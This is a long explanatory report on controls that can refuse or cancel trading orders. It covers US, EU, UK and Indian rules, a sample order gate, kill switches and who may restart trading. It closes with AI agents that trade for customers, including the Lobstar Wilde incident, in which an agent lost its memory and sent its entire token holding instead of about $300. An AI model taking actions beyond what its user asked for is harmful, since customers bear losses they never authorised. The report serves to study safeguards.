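The amount a payment is checked against also matters. The total of 620,000 bitcoin was more than 13 times what Bithumb's wallets held, and even the largest single prize was more than they held. But if the employee had made the same mistake with ten prizes of 2,000 won, the system would have credited 20,000 bitcoin. A check against all the coins in the wallets would have allowed that, although nearly all of them belonged to other customers. A check against the 175 bitcoin that Bithumb owned, or against the planned prize money of 20,000 won, would have blocked it.

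## What the law requires firms and exchanges to be able to stop

South Korea's five-minute ledger check for crypto exchanges is unusually exact. Laws on share and futures trading require a firm or exchange to be able to refuse orders, and sometimes to cancel them, but usually let it choose its own limits. In US share trading this duty falls on the broker, in the EU and the UK mainly on the firm that runs the algorithm, and in US futures and Indian retail trading largely on the exchange.

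### The broker's duty in US share trading

The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November, six months after the flash crash. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to any broker that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including one that lets customers use its connection. Only brokers can be members of US stock exchanges, so nearly every order that reaches an exchange passes through a firm covered by the rule. Before the rule, some brokers let fast traders send orders in the brokers' names without any check.

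Paragraph (b) of the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* gives brokers a general duty to set up, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, a broker must avoid endangering itself, other firms, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system.

The first requirement in paragraph (c) is that the controls reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. Suppose a broker sets a customer's threshold at $50 million. If the customer has bought $30 million of shares today and has another $15 million of buy orders waiting, the broker's system must reject a new $10 million buy order, because it would bring the total to $55 million. The SEC expects brokers to count an order on entry rather than waiting for it to trade, which avoids the delay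 built into Knight's position limits.

The second control is against mistakes. The broker must reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. It can apply these limits to single orders or to orders over a short period. Limits over a period are important because a faulty program may send only small orders. Knight's router made trades of about 100 shares each. No sensible limit on the size of a single order would have stopped them, but a limit on the number of shares bought in ten seconds could have.

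Paragraph (c) also requires the broker to refuse any order that fails a legal requirement that must be met before the order is entered, such as the duty to locate shares before selling them short. The broker must allow only people it has approved to use its trading systems, and must ensure that its surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately.

Paragraph (d) requires these controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A customer's own limits do not count, because the customer could change them. The only exception is for a customer that is also a broker. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff explained in 2014 that a broker may assign specific regulatory controls to such a customer by contract if the customer is better placed to operate them and is not trading for its own account. The exception does not cover the financial limits. A broker may use an independent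 supplier's tools but must control the settings itself.

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and fix any problems promptly. The chief executive must then certify each year that the controls comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certification. The rule does not prescribe a particular test, so a review can be as narrow as Knight's was.

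The rule does not require a kill switch or set a time for stopping a program. A broker can refuse an order without either, because the refusal has to come before the order reaches the market. But a check on entry cannot cancel an order that was acceptable when the broker let it through and later became unwanted. No general US rule requires brokers to be able to cancel all open orders at once, although many can.

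The main requirement for stock exchanges is Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014. It covers the capacity, resilience and testing of an exchange's own systems, so it is more relevant to problems like the J-Com cancellation failure than to a member's runaway program.

### The CFTC's detailed proposal and its replacement

The futures regulator, the CFTC, first tried to write much more detailed rules. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015 and revised the proposal in November 2016, according to its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

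Morgan Lewis's *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) notes that the proposed Regulation AT would have required firms that trade their own money by algorithm to register with the CFTC. These firms would also have had to limit the size of their orders and the number of messages they sent. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Publishes New Wide-Ranging Automated Trading Rule For Futures* adds that they would have had to follow standards for developing, testing and monitoring their systems, and send reports on their controls to the exchanges. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* notes that firms at several stages of a trade would each have had to check the orders. The proposal would also have let the CFTC inspect trading firms' source code, which the industry strongly opposed.

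The CFTC withdrew its proposed rules on automated trading in June 2020. Firms had objected that the rules were too prescriptive, that the benefits did not justify the costs, and that controls at several stages would be redundant. The last objection is the weakest, because in 2022 Citigroup's second set of controls suspended most of the mistaken orders that the first had let through. Without the second set, the loss would probably have been far larger.

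The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) replaced the proposal with three principles that apply only to exchanges. An exchange must have rules for its participants to prevent, detect and limit market disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls, and it must promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption. Each exchange chooses its own controls and their settings.

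The principles don't directly cover the trading firms, which know what they intended to trade. The CFTC had partly dealt with this gap in 2012, when it required clearing brokers to set limits for each customer and to screen electronic orders against those limits automatically. Regulation AT would have placed a direct duty on firms that trade only their own money, but under the principles these firms have only the duties that an exchange or a clearing broker imposes on them.

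### The kill function in the EU and the UK

MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments, has applied since January 2018. Article 17 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. The firm must also test and monitor its systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

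Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, desks and clients. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client produced each order. Knight's staff lacked this information, so they could see a huge position but not where it came from.

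The duty in Article 12 is narrower than what traders usually mean by a kill switch, because it covers cancelling existing orders but not refusing new ones. If Knight had cancelled every open order at 9:35, its router would have sent more within a fraction of a second. Article 14 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or system without causing disorder in the market, and a policy on when to use the kill function.

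Article 12 leaves people at the firm to decide whether to use the kill function, and does not require it to act automatically. Article 15 requires automatic pre-trade controls, which consist of price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and a maximum number of messages. It also requires the limit on repeated executions that FIA recommends. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it.

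Article 15 also lets a firm override a control that has blocked an order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. An employee who lifted blocks on his own, as one did at Goldman Sachs in 2013, would clearly break this rule, but the rule would not stop him unless the software enforced it.

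The standard does set a time limit for monitoring alerts, which must reach staff within five seconds of the event that causes them. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner". Fast alerts achieve little if staff do not respond, as when Citigroup's staff did not act on the 284 alerts on their screen.

Once a year, a firm must also test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test covers the trading systems, the pre-trade controls and the kill function, and must not affect live trading. Testing under heavy load is valuable because firms often need to stop trading when traffic is heaviest, which is when Knight's position monitor fell behind.

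Several other articles address mistakes from the earlier cases. A person named by senior management must authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update. The firm must record who made each change and who approved it, and must tell the traders in charge of the algorithm about changes to its functions. Goldman's monitoring unit did not know about the new system, which had gone live the day before the firm's error.

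### UK law since Citigroup's mistake

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The current UK text, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires the same kill function and pre-trade controls as the EU's. The FCA revised the article on annual self-assessment in October 2025. A firm must still assess its systems every year, have its risk managers write the report and get senior management's approval, but the article now refers to the FCA's handbook for part of the procedure.

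The general duty in Article 17 is in chapter 7A of the FCA's Market Conduct rules, which Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* lists alongside RTS 6. When it fined Citigroup, the FCA relied on this chapter and on its broad principles on care and risk management. The Prudential Regulation Authority applied the algorithmic trading part of its own rulebook.

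None of these rules explicitly required the limit that Citigroup lacked, a cap on the total value of a basket. RTS 6 requires a maximum value for each order, and the bank had set one at $2 billion. The regulators had to rely on the general requirements that a firm's limits be suitable for its business and prevent erroneous orders. This let them punish a gap that nobody had foreseen when writing the standard, but a compliance officer who checked RTS 6 article by article could have missed it.

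### Stops at European exchanges

A second technical standard, RTS 7, covers trading venues. A venue must limit the number of orders each member sends per second, have a way to manage volatility and apply its own pre-trade controls, according to the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). It must also be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator.

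The venue needs its own kill function, partly so that it can cancel a member's orders on request when a technical problem prevents the member from deleting them. Mizuho had this problem with its J-Com order in 2005, and the Tokyo exchange's staff had no way to cancel the order for it. A firm's kill function only sends cancellations, which the exchange's software must then carry out. A kill function at the exchange would also have failed if it had used the same faulty code.

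The EU and UK versions of RTS 7 are both under revision. In its *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, proposed a new version with additional rules on trading halts. The FCA proposed in July 2026 to move the UK provisions into its handbook, with final rules expected in the first half of 2027 (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026)).

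### India's tagged algorithms

India's market regulator, SEBI, has had guidelines for brokers and institutions on algorithmic trading since March 2012. Private investors later began to trade by program through APIs, which let one piece of software send orders to another. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) brings these investors under the regulatory framework.

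Brokers need the exchange's permission for every algorithm they offer to private investors, and for any later change to it. Investors who write their own programs must register them through their broker if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the industry. They may share a registered program only with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Companies that supply algorithms must join an approved list at the exchange. SEBI does not regulate these companies directly, but the broker is responsible for them as its agents.

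Each order from one of these programs carries an identifier issued by the exchange, which must be able to use a kill switch on all orders with a particular algorithm's identifier. SEBI describes the switch as the last level of defence and expects it to halt trading automatically on preset conditions. India goes further here than the EU, where a firm's kill function may depend entirely on a person.

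Knight's chief executive objected that an exchange's kill switch might cut off a whole firm. A switch for a single algorithm also avoids that problem, but it can only be as precise as the tags on the orders. According to NSE (2025), some orders from private investors' own connections and from brokers' websites and apps carry a common tag, twelve fours followed by one more digit. This tag seems to mark an order as automated without identifying the program that sent it, so the exchange would also need the client's details to stop the right program.

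The rules were due to start in August 2025, but most brokers were not ready, and SEBI delayed them twice. In its second extension, SEBI (2025) required unprepared brokers to apply to register at least one strategy by the end of October, finish registering their products and a few strategies by the end of November, and join a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. Brokers that missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. Exchanges must test every algorithm in simulation, but the circular does not require them to rehearse using the kill switch.

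### How the duties compare

| Rules | Who must be able to stop orders | Must the stop be automatic? | How quickly? | Must someone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | The broker | Yes, by rejecting orders | Before the order reaches the market | Yearly review and certificate, no set test |
| US futures | The exchange and the clearing broker | Yes, for checks on entry | Before the trade | General tests of the exchange's systems |
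| EU and UK firms | The firm running the algorithm | Yes for pre-trade controls, no for the kill function | Kill function "immediately", alerts within five seconds | Yearly, at twice the recent peak |
| EU and UK venues | The venue | Yes for pre-trade controls, no for the kill function | No time given | Yearly self-assessment |
| Indian retail algorithms | The exchange, for each algorithm | Expected, on preset conditions | No time given | Simulation of each algorithm |

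European law sets a time limit for alerts and requires cancellation to be immediate. No regime in the table limits the time for deciding whether to cancel, which took Knight most of its 45 minutes. A legal deadline for that decision would be hard to write, because cancelling good orders also does damage and someone may need time to identify the bad ones. Automatic refusal of orders avoids this problem, and all five regimes require some form of it.

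### What supervisors have found

The FCA examined ten firms that trade their own money by algorithm for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran the checks in their own gateways, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's systems. Most had clear procedures for introducing new algorithms. Firms typically began with small trial trades in the live market and watched them closely.

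Most of the weaknesses concerned who was responsible for the controls and how well staff understood them. Some firms had not written down who owned their pre-trade controls. At some, compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked, which made it hard to question them. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, and some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the supplier's simulations. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had asked two of the ten firms to attest formally that they were making progress.

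This is moderately good news, but it comes from a small sample that did not include banks like Citigroup. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It does not report sending orders to test the limits, and its published findings do not mention the kill function. Documents are weak evidence that a control works, since Knight and Citigroup had both done self-assessments before their failures.

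The crash in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's sale set off in 2022 prompted ESMA to organise a wider review with national regulators in 2024. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. In response, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives national supervisors non-binding guidance on what to look for.

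Several passages address the failures in earlier cases. A limit that a trader or desk can override does not count as a hard block. Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018 after an exchange rejected an order of 3.5 million shares. To dismiss a soft block, a trader should have to actively do something, such as retype the order's details. That would have given the trader in 2022 a second chance to notice 58 million in the wrong field.

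ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order so that a faulty algorithm cannot loop. Knight lacked this comparison. Fourteen years later, ESMA explicitly expects it, but the binding text still does not list it separately. Firms should test their controls before first use, after a major change and after any incident that casts doubt on them. A firm that rents its algorithm from a supplier must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

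US evidence comes mainly from penalties. Knight's $12 million settlement in 2013 was the first under the rule. In 2014 the SEC fined Morgan Stanley $4 million. The bank had raised a small broker's daily limit from $200 million to $500 million, and then to $750 million, without proper checks, while one of the broker's employees was buying Apple shares as part of a fraud. The SEC fined Goldman $7 million in 2015. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 after its orders had disrupted the market at least 15 times. The SEC found Merrill's limits too high to be of use. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill would have accepted a single order for 5 million, or 63 days' trading.

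Cases like these come to light because something went wrong, so they are little guide to how many brokers comply. A missing control was only one of the problems. Merrill and Morgan Stanley both had a threshold, and the dispute was over where they had set it.

### Who should choose the numbers

Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, and ESMA likewise lets firms set their own limits according to their risk tolerance, their type of trading and the market. Critics can fairly object that this leaves the most important decision to the firm, which has the least reason to be strict. A firm loses money every time a tight limit blocks a good order, while a loose limit costs it nothing until a rare accident. Other people may then bear part of the loss, as the investors who sold European shares in May 2022 did. A firm may also learn that its limit was unreasonable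 only after an accident brings in the regulator.

The usual argument against setting one numerical limit for all firms is that it would not suit most of them. A $5 million order is routine in a large company's shares but could equal several days' trading in a small company's. A limit high enough for a bank that hedges $1.1 billion positions would never stop anything at a small broker, and the broker's limit would halt the bank's ordinary business. Because volatility changes, a fixed price limit could also be too loose in a quiet month and too tight in a crisis. Even Regulation AT, which firms attacked as too prescriptive, let them choose their own settings.

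But the reply applies only to fixed amounts, and a regulator could use ratios instead. RTS 6 already does this for stress tests, where twice a firm's own peak is demanding for firms of any size. A limit on order size could be a share of the average number of shares traded each day. A limit of 95%, like the one Citigroup did not apply to orders bound for its algorithms, would have stopped both Citigroup's mistaken basket and Merrill's 5 million shares. Firms that need to trade more than a day's volume, over a week for example, could ask for approval in advance. Capping the total at the size of the parent order needs even less judgement, because the client has already supplied the number.

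## How to build refusal into the path of an order

A limit works only if every order has to pass it. Knight's $2 million limit was not on the path of any order. In a recent preprint, Wu and colleagues describe a way to test whether a check can prevent an action, by looking for the smallest groups of parties that could together make the action happen.

### The smallest groups that can make a trade happen

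The analysis starts with one specific action, such as the purchase of 500 shares on an exchange. The analyst lists every route by which it could happen, including maintenance connections, software updates and emergency overrides, and notes who controls each indispensable step. Components under common control count as a single party, however many machines are involved. If Req(w) is the set of parties that route w needs, a group X has execution authority when

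**Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one feasible route w**

A group is minimal if it would lose this power without any one of its members.

An order's path might include a trader who enters a parent order, a router that splits it, a broker's gate that can refuse child orders, and an exchange. The minimal groups depend on how these four are connected.

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can make the trade happen |
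|---|---|
| The router connects directly to the exchange | Router, exchange |
| An independent gate is on the only route | Router, gate, exchange |
| The same staff control the router and the gate | Router and gate as one party, exchange |
| The gate is independent, but the router has a spare connection around it | Router, exchange |
| The independent gate also holds the trader's parent order | Trader, router, gate, exchange |

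The trader is not in the first group because a faulty router can send a child order that nobody requested. An independent gate adds another point where an order can be refused and stopped, unless the order has a second route. If the gate also checks the parent order, the router cannot buy anything the trader has not requested.

But a gate can belong to every group and still refuse nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore add four tests: whether a party upstream can change the gate's rule, supply everything the gate checks, disable it while trading continues, or avoid it. A gate that gets the size of the parent order from the router fails the second test, because a router with a faulty count can report any size. Goldman's block failed the third because an employee could lift it and orders kept flowing. A gate passes that test if switching it off also stops all trading.

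A forgotten maintenance connection can change how many parties an action requires. The preprint's longest example is the company's own device for signing digital messages. Five parties normally had to contribute to a signature, but one of them could replace the certificates that identified two of the others. The components were therefore less independent than they looked, and only three parties were necessary.

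### An order gate, check by check

The gate below handles orders to buy one share. It runs outside the router, keeps its own records and holds the only connection to the exchange. The limits are invented.

```
on each message from the router:

  if it is a cancellation:
      forward it and finish

  if any limit for this share is missing:           refuse
  if the last market price is over 1 second old:    refuse
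  if 300 orders have gone out in the past second:   refuse
  if quantity > 2,000 shares:                       refuse
  if quantity × last market price > $50,000:        refuse
  if order price is over 3% from the market price:  refuse

  committed = shares already bought for this parent
              + shares in its open orders
  if committed + quantity > parent quantity:        refuse

  exposure = current position + all open buy orders
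  if exposure + quantity > 100,000 shares:          refuse

  record the order as open, then forward it
```

Cancellations go straight through because FIA advises that a limit on message rates should never reject them. FIA also advises that systems block orders in any instrument that has no size limit, so that forgetting to set one stops trading in that instrument. The same checks should apply when the router changes an existing order. Otherwise it could enter an order for 100 shares and then raise it to 100,000.

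The gate values each order at the market price, not the order's own price. Mizuho's mistaken J-Com order was worth ¥610,000 at its own price but about ¥410 billion at the exchange's quote.

The check on the price's age comes early in the list because two later checks depend on that price. If the data feed freezes at $20 while the share falls to $15, an order to buy at $20 passes the price collar, which compares it with the frozen price, and only the age check refuses it. A broken feed can also send wrong prices with fresh timestamps, so FIA suggests also checking the gap between buying and selling prices and the deviation from an average.

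The gate must check and record each order as a single step. If several orders arrive together and it checks two before recording either, it may approve both even though their total exceeds the limit.

Suppose a trader wants to buy 10,000 shares at about $20, but the router loses count and sends 200 orders a second for 500 shares each. The firm starts with no position, and every order trades immediately. The table shows when each check, on its own, would first refuse an order.

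| Check | First refusal | Shares bought by then |
|---|---|---|
| Child total against parent quantity | Order 21, after 0.1 seconds | 10,000 |
| Position including open orders | Order 201, after 1 second | 100,000 |
| Message rate | Never | No limit |
| Order size | Never | No limit |
| Order value | Never | No limit |
| Price collar | Never, while each order stays near the market price | No limit |
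| Age of market data | Never, while the feed works | No limit |

With all the checks on, the comparison with the parent order triggers first, and the client gets the 10,000 shares requested. The position check alone would leave 90,000 unwanted shares, worth $1.8 million. With neither check, the router would buy 6 million shares in a minute.

A stricter message limit of 100 orders a second would not solve the problem, because the gate would refuse half of the stream but still let through 50,000 shares a second. The position check works within a second because it counts orders as the gate forwards them. If it counted only completed trades, and reports of them arrived two seconds late, the firm would have 300,000 shares before the first refusal.

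Other faults set off other checks. A router that confuses price and quantity will probably hit the size limit, and one that works from old data will hit the limit on data age. In *Algorithm approval process*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to have at least controls on message rate, order frequency, stale data, order and position size, and exposure to each counterparty. A firm must also be able to tell where each order came from. The minimum list does not include a comparison with the parent order, the check that worked best in this example.

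The faulty router goes on sending 200 orders a second after the first refusal, so the gate should disconnect it after a few refusals. Citigroup's software instead treated each of its 58 blocked orders as a separate event.

### Why FIA puts local controls first

In its 2024 guidance, FIA recommends localized pre-trade controls, rather than credit controls, as the main protection against system failures, errors and unauthorised access, because a local control can be specific to one instrument, trader or system. The trader, broker and exchange can also each apply the same kind of check, such as a size limit, for a different purpose. The trader sets its limit according to its own appetite for risk, the broker according to its review of the customer, and the exchange to protect the market in that product. FIA also notes that credit limits depend on the customer's full exposure, which a broker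 can work out only after the trade.

FIA calls a position limit inside one system a "speed bump" because the system may not have data on the firm's positions at the start of the day or its trades elsewhere. The 100,000-share limit in the example prevents accidental overtrading through that system, but it does not measure the firm's total risk.

FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) made this recommendation in almost the same words. FIA represents the firms that would have to install the controls, and in 2015 it opposed detailed rules on how to build them, arguing that such rules go out of date and can add risk. It also says the controls have worked in volatile markets when firms used them, but gives no figures. The faulty router's speed is better support for the recommendation, because no person can act in time at 100,000 shares a second.

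### Stops that still work when the gate does not

A gate can have faults, and it cannot remove an order it has already forwarded. Four other mechanisms help, but each depends on a network, a clock or a monitor, either human or software.

A permission that expires must be renewed for trading to continue. Suppose a monitor sends the gate a renewal every second, and each renewal lasts three seconds. If the monitor crashes, trading stops within three seconds, even if nobody notices the crash. The faulty router could buy up to 300,000 shares in that time if no other check stops it.

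A shorter permission reduces that figure but causes more false stops. If the network loses one renewal in 100 at random, it loses three in a row about once in a million attempts. With a trading day of six and a half hours, that is about one false stop every 43 trading days. If permission lasts only two seconds, two losses in a row stop trading, which happens more than twice a day. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false stops would be more frequent than this in both cases.

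Expiry can also apply to a parent order. If the 2010 selling program had needed renewal every five minutes, its owner would have had to decide at 2:37, 2:42 and 2:47 whether to keep selling. FIA's list of controls does not include expiring permission, although its limit on repeated executions has a similar effect.

Cancellation on disconnection is meant to remove resting orders that a firm can no longer manage. The exchange may detect the lost connection when a regular signal, called a heartbeat, stops arriving. FIA recommends cancelling only the orders from the failed connection, because the firm's other connections may still work. If the firm's whole network is down, this may be the only automatic way left to remove its orders. But it does not stop a runaway router whose connection still works.

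Exchange-run kill switches became common in the US after Knight's losses. In *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, Flanagan (2012) reported that the exchange operators Direct Edge and Bats had built automatic and manual switches into their matching software within four months of the losses. Critics predicted that exchanges would set the limits too high or act too slowly, and would struggle to tell a runaway program from a busy one. All three objections still apply to a switch that measures only total volume. Wu and colleagues would not count an unrelated kill switch as a gate's veto, because the gate itself has to refuse the order.

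FIA wants kill switches that can stop a single customer or trading system. A firm's own switch may be separate from its trading software, and both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate it. If a broker stops a customer from trading, the customer should not be able to reverse the decision. Exchanges should also offer a separate way to see and cancel open orders, which a broker's staff can use if the customer's systems are down.

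The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic switches, to decide in advance what happens to open orders, and to test the switches periodically, including how quickly they work. Speed matters because the delay determines the loss. In the example, each extra second adds $2 million of unwanted purchases.

Drop copies, which are independent copies of trade reports, help a firm detect a fault. The exchange sends them over a separate feed as each trade happens, and includes rejections and cancellations. A program can continuously compare them with the firm's own records. If the router reports 10,000 shares and the exchange reports 60,000, the firm can disconnect the router before finding the cause.

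| Mechanism | If the network fails | If the clock fails | If the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring permission | Renewals stop, and so does trading | A slow clock keeps an old permission alive | Trading stops if the monitor is silent, but continues if it renews without checking |
| Cancellation on disconnection | The exchange tries to cancel resting orders | A slow timer leaves orders in the book for longer | Orders stay in the book |
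| Exchange-held kill switch | The firm may be unable to send the command, but the exchange can still act | An automatic switch may miscount orders per second | Nobody triggers it, and trading continues |
| Copies of trade reports | The firm works from an outdated position | Reports appear out of order, which hides real gaps or creates false ones | Nobody sees the mismatch |

Only expiring permission stops trading when the monitor goes silent. It works best if the monitor renews permission only while recent trade reports match the firm's records. The gate should measure the three seconds with its own timer, and each renewal should include a fresh number from the gate. Otherwise, a renewal delayed for ten seconds in a congested network could extend a permission that should have ended.

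### What refusal costs

FIA warned in 2015 that complicated pre-trade functions can heavily constrain an automated system. A simple gate adds little delay. If its checks take ten microseconds, they would add about a quarter of one percent to the 4.2-millisecond round trip of 2011. But a firm racing a rival for the same shares can lose by less than ten microseconds. Checks at the exchange avoid this problem because every participant's orders have to pass them. The FCA found that many of the ten trading firms it reviewed in 2025 ran checks on their own servers anyway, so even fast firms seem able to tolerate the delay.

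False refusals are a more serious expense. Suppose a firm sends 200,000 good orders a day and its gate wrongly refuses one in 10,000, at an average cost of $50 in lost business. That comes to $1,000 a day, or about $250,000 a year. The gate pays for itself if it prevents a $50 million accident at least once every 200 years. However, wrong refusals are likely to cluster in volatile markets, when a missed trade costs most, so losses on the worst days would be higher than this average.

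The comparison with the parent order should cause few mistaken refusals, but it needs current information. If the client raises the order from 10,000 shares to 15,000 and the gate does not receive the change, it refuses 5,000 shares that the client wants.

A stop can also increase the firm's risk. Suppose a bank has bought $100 million of shares for a client's trade and is selling index futures as a hedge. It has sold $40 million of futures when a kill switch cancels the rest. The bank now has $60 million exposed to the market, and a 2% fall would cost it $1.2 million that the full hedge would have offset. The RTS 6 chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to plan other ways to manage their open orders and positions in an emergency. This bank could keep a second, manually operated connection with its own limits so that staff can finish the hedge.

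### Stopping, reducing or slowing

A gate can block some orders without stopping all trading. According to FIA, some kill switches block orders that add risk but let through those that reduce it. A firm with 90,000 unwanted shares could then sell them but not buy more.

This rule works only if the firm's record of its position is accurate. If the record shows 90,000 shares but the firm owns none, every sale that the gate accepts as a reduction creates a new short position. The gate must also count open orders, or two orders to sell the same 90,000 shares could both pass. The rule does not stop a faulty program from selling shares the firm does own. If the firm holds a million shares, a router selling 100,000 a second can sell them all in ten seconds, because each sale reduces the position and so passes the gate.

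Hedges are even harder to handle. The bank needs to sell $60 million more futures to reduce its total risk, but this increases its futures position, so a gate that checks only futures will refuse the sale. A system that combines shares and futures would allow it, but that system needs data on positions across the whole firm, which local gates don't have.

Slowing the router gives staff time without abandoning a hedge or withdrawing all of a market maker's orders. At two orders a second instead of 200, the faulty router buys $1.2 million of shares in a minute rather than $120 million. If the fault is already certain, slowing the router still allows $1.2 million of unwanted purchases a minute.

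The best response depends on which check has failed. An order that exceeds the parent quantity has no legitimate purpose, so the gate should completely stop the router that sent it. A breach of the position limit may come from genuine trading, so it is better to allow only orders that reduce the position, with a price collar and a speed limit still in force. An unusual message rate is weak evidence of a fault, so the gate should slow the messages before it blocks them. If the firm does not know its position, it should stop everything except cancellations and any hedge that a person has checked.

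### Who may restart trading

Anyone who can restart a system alone can undo the stop. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the analyst must list the power to restart, and a trader who holds it may no longer need approval at the gate. The PRA expects a person to intervene before trading resumes after a kill switch has been used. PRA (2018) adds that a firm's governance rules should assign an owner to these controls. The FIA asks for an authorised person to switch a strategy back on, and prefers that staff independent of trading manage position limits.

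The same independence makes sense for a restart. The trader can explain what the orders were for, and the technology team can explain the fault, but both are under pressure to resume. The decision should be made by someone who is responsible for risk and cannot change the router. If the broker or exchange imposed the stop, its staff should also have to agree.

The decision needs evidence that the person can check:

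- The firm's records match the exchange's trade reports, and staff can account for every open order.
- Staff have identified the fault, or have disconnected the component that contains it.
- The clients still want the unfilled parts of their parent orders.
- The gate refuses a deliberately oversized order in a test that cannot reach the market.

Trading can sometimes resume without a full diagnosis. If one of eight routers is faulty and staff have compared and tested the software on the other seven, those seven can restart. Trading should begin with low limits and a permission that expires soon, much as firms try out new algorithms with small trades. If the gate starts with a position limit of 1,000 shares instead of 100,000, a mistaken restart can build a position at most 1% as large before the gate refuses further orders.

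## AI agents that place trades for customers

In 2026 several US trading platforms began letting private customers hand their trading to an AI agent. Such an agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it act on the customer's account. Unlike the programs in the earlier cases, which followed rules that a programmer had written, an agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, chooses its own steps and sends the orders itself, with the customer's permission.

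### From a sentence to an order

Robinhood (2026), a large US broker for private investors, opened its systems to outside agents on 27 May. Customers connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives a model a list of actions it can request from other software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten actions in June. Seven look up information, such as prices and positions. Of the other three, one simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an order.

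Simulating an order and placing it are separate requests, and nothing in the list requires the agent to simulate an order before placing it. Any warning goes to the agent, so the customer may never see it, whereas the trader at Citigroup in 2022 had the warnings on the screen.

A sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in one day. Suppose the stock is down 2% by 10 a.m. and stays there until the market closes at 4 p.m. The customer probably wants one purchase, but an agent that checks the price every minute and buys each time would make 360 purchases, totaling $36,000. A limit on order size wouldn't block any of them, just as it wouldn't have blocked the small orders from Knight's router.

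An ordinary program could contain the same mistake, but a programmer would have had to write the rule down, and a test could reveal the fault before trading began. A language model may interpret the same sentence differently on different days, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The instruction also doesn't set a total amount to buy, so an order gate that compares purchases with a parent order would have nothing to compare them with unless the customer added a ceiling, such as $100 a day.

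### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency. Instead it sent its entire holding of one token, which it valued in a post at a quarter of a million dollars. This was a payment error by one agent with its own wallet and no broker. It caused no wider crash, although the token's price briefly fell sharply.

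The fullest account is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* by the agent's builder, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who blogs as pashpashpash. Pash gave the agent a wallet holding $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

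The trouble began with a software crash. A tool name in the agent's conversation record exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every further request that included the record. Pash had to start a new session, which erased the agent's working memory. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk before shortening a long conversation, but the crash did not trigger this step.

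Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. These included its routine of tipping beggars, but the agent did not recover the record that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

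HodlFM, a crypto news site, reported an outsider's alternative theory that the agent had misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* repeated those figures as fact. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he could inspect the agent's records, and because it explains why the agent sent exactly what it held, which a decimal error would have matched only by coincidence.

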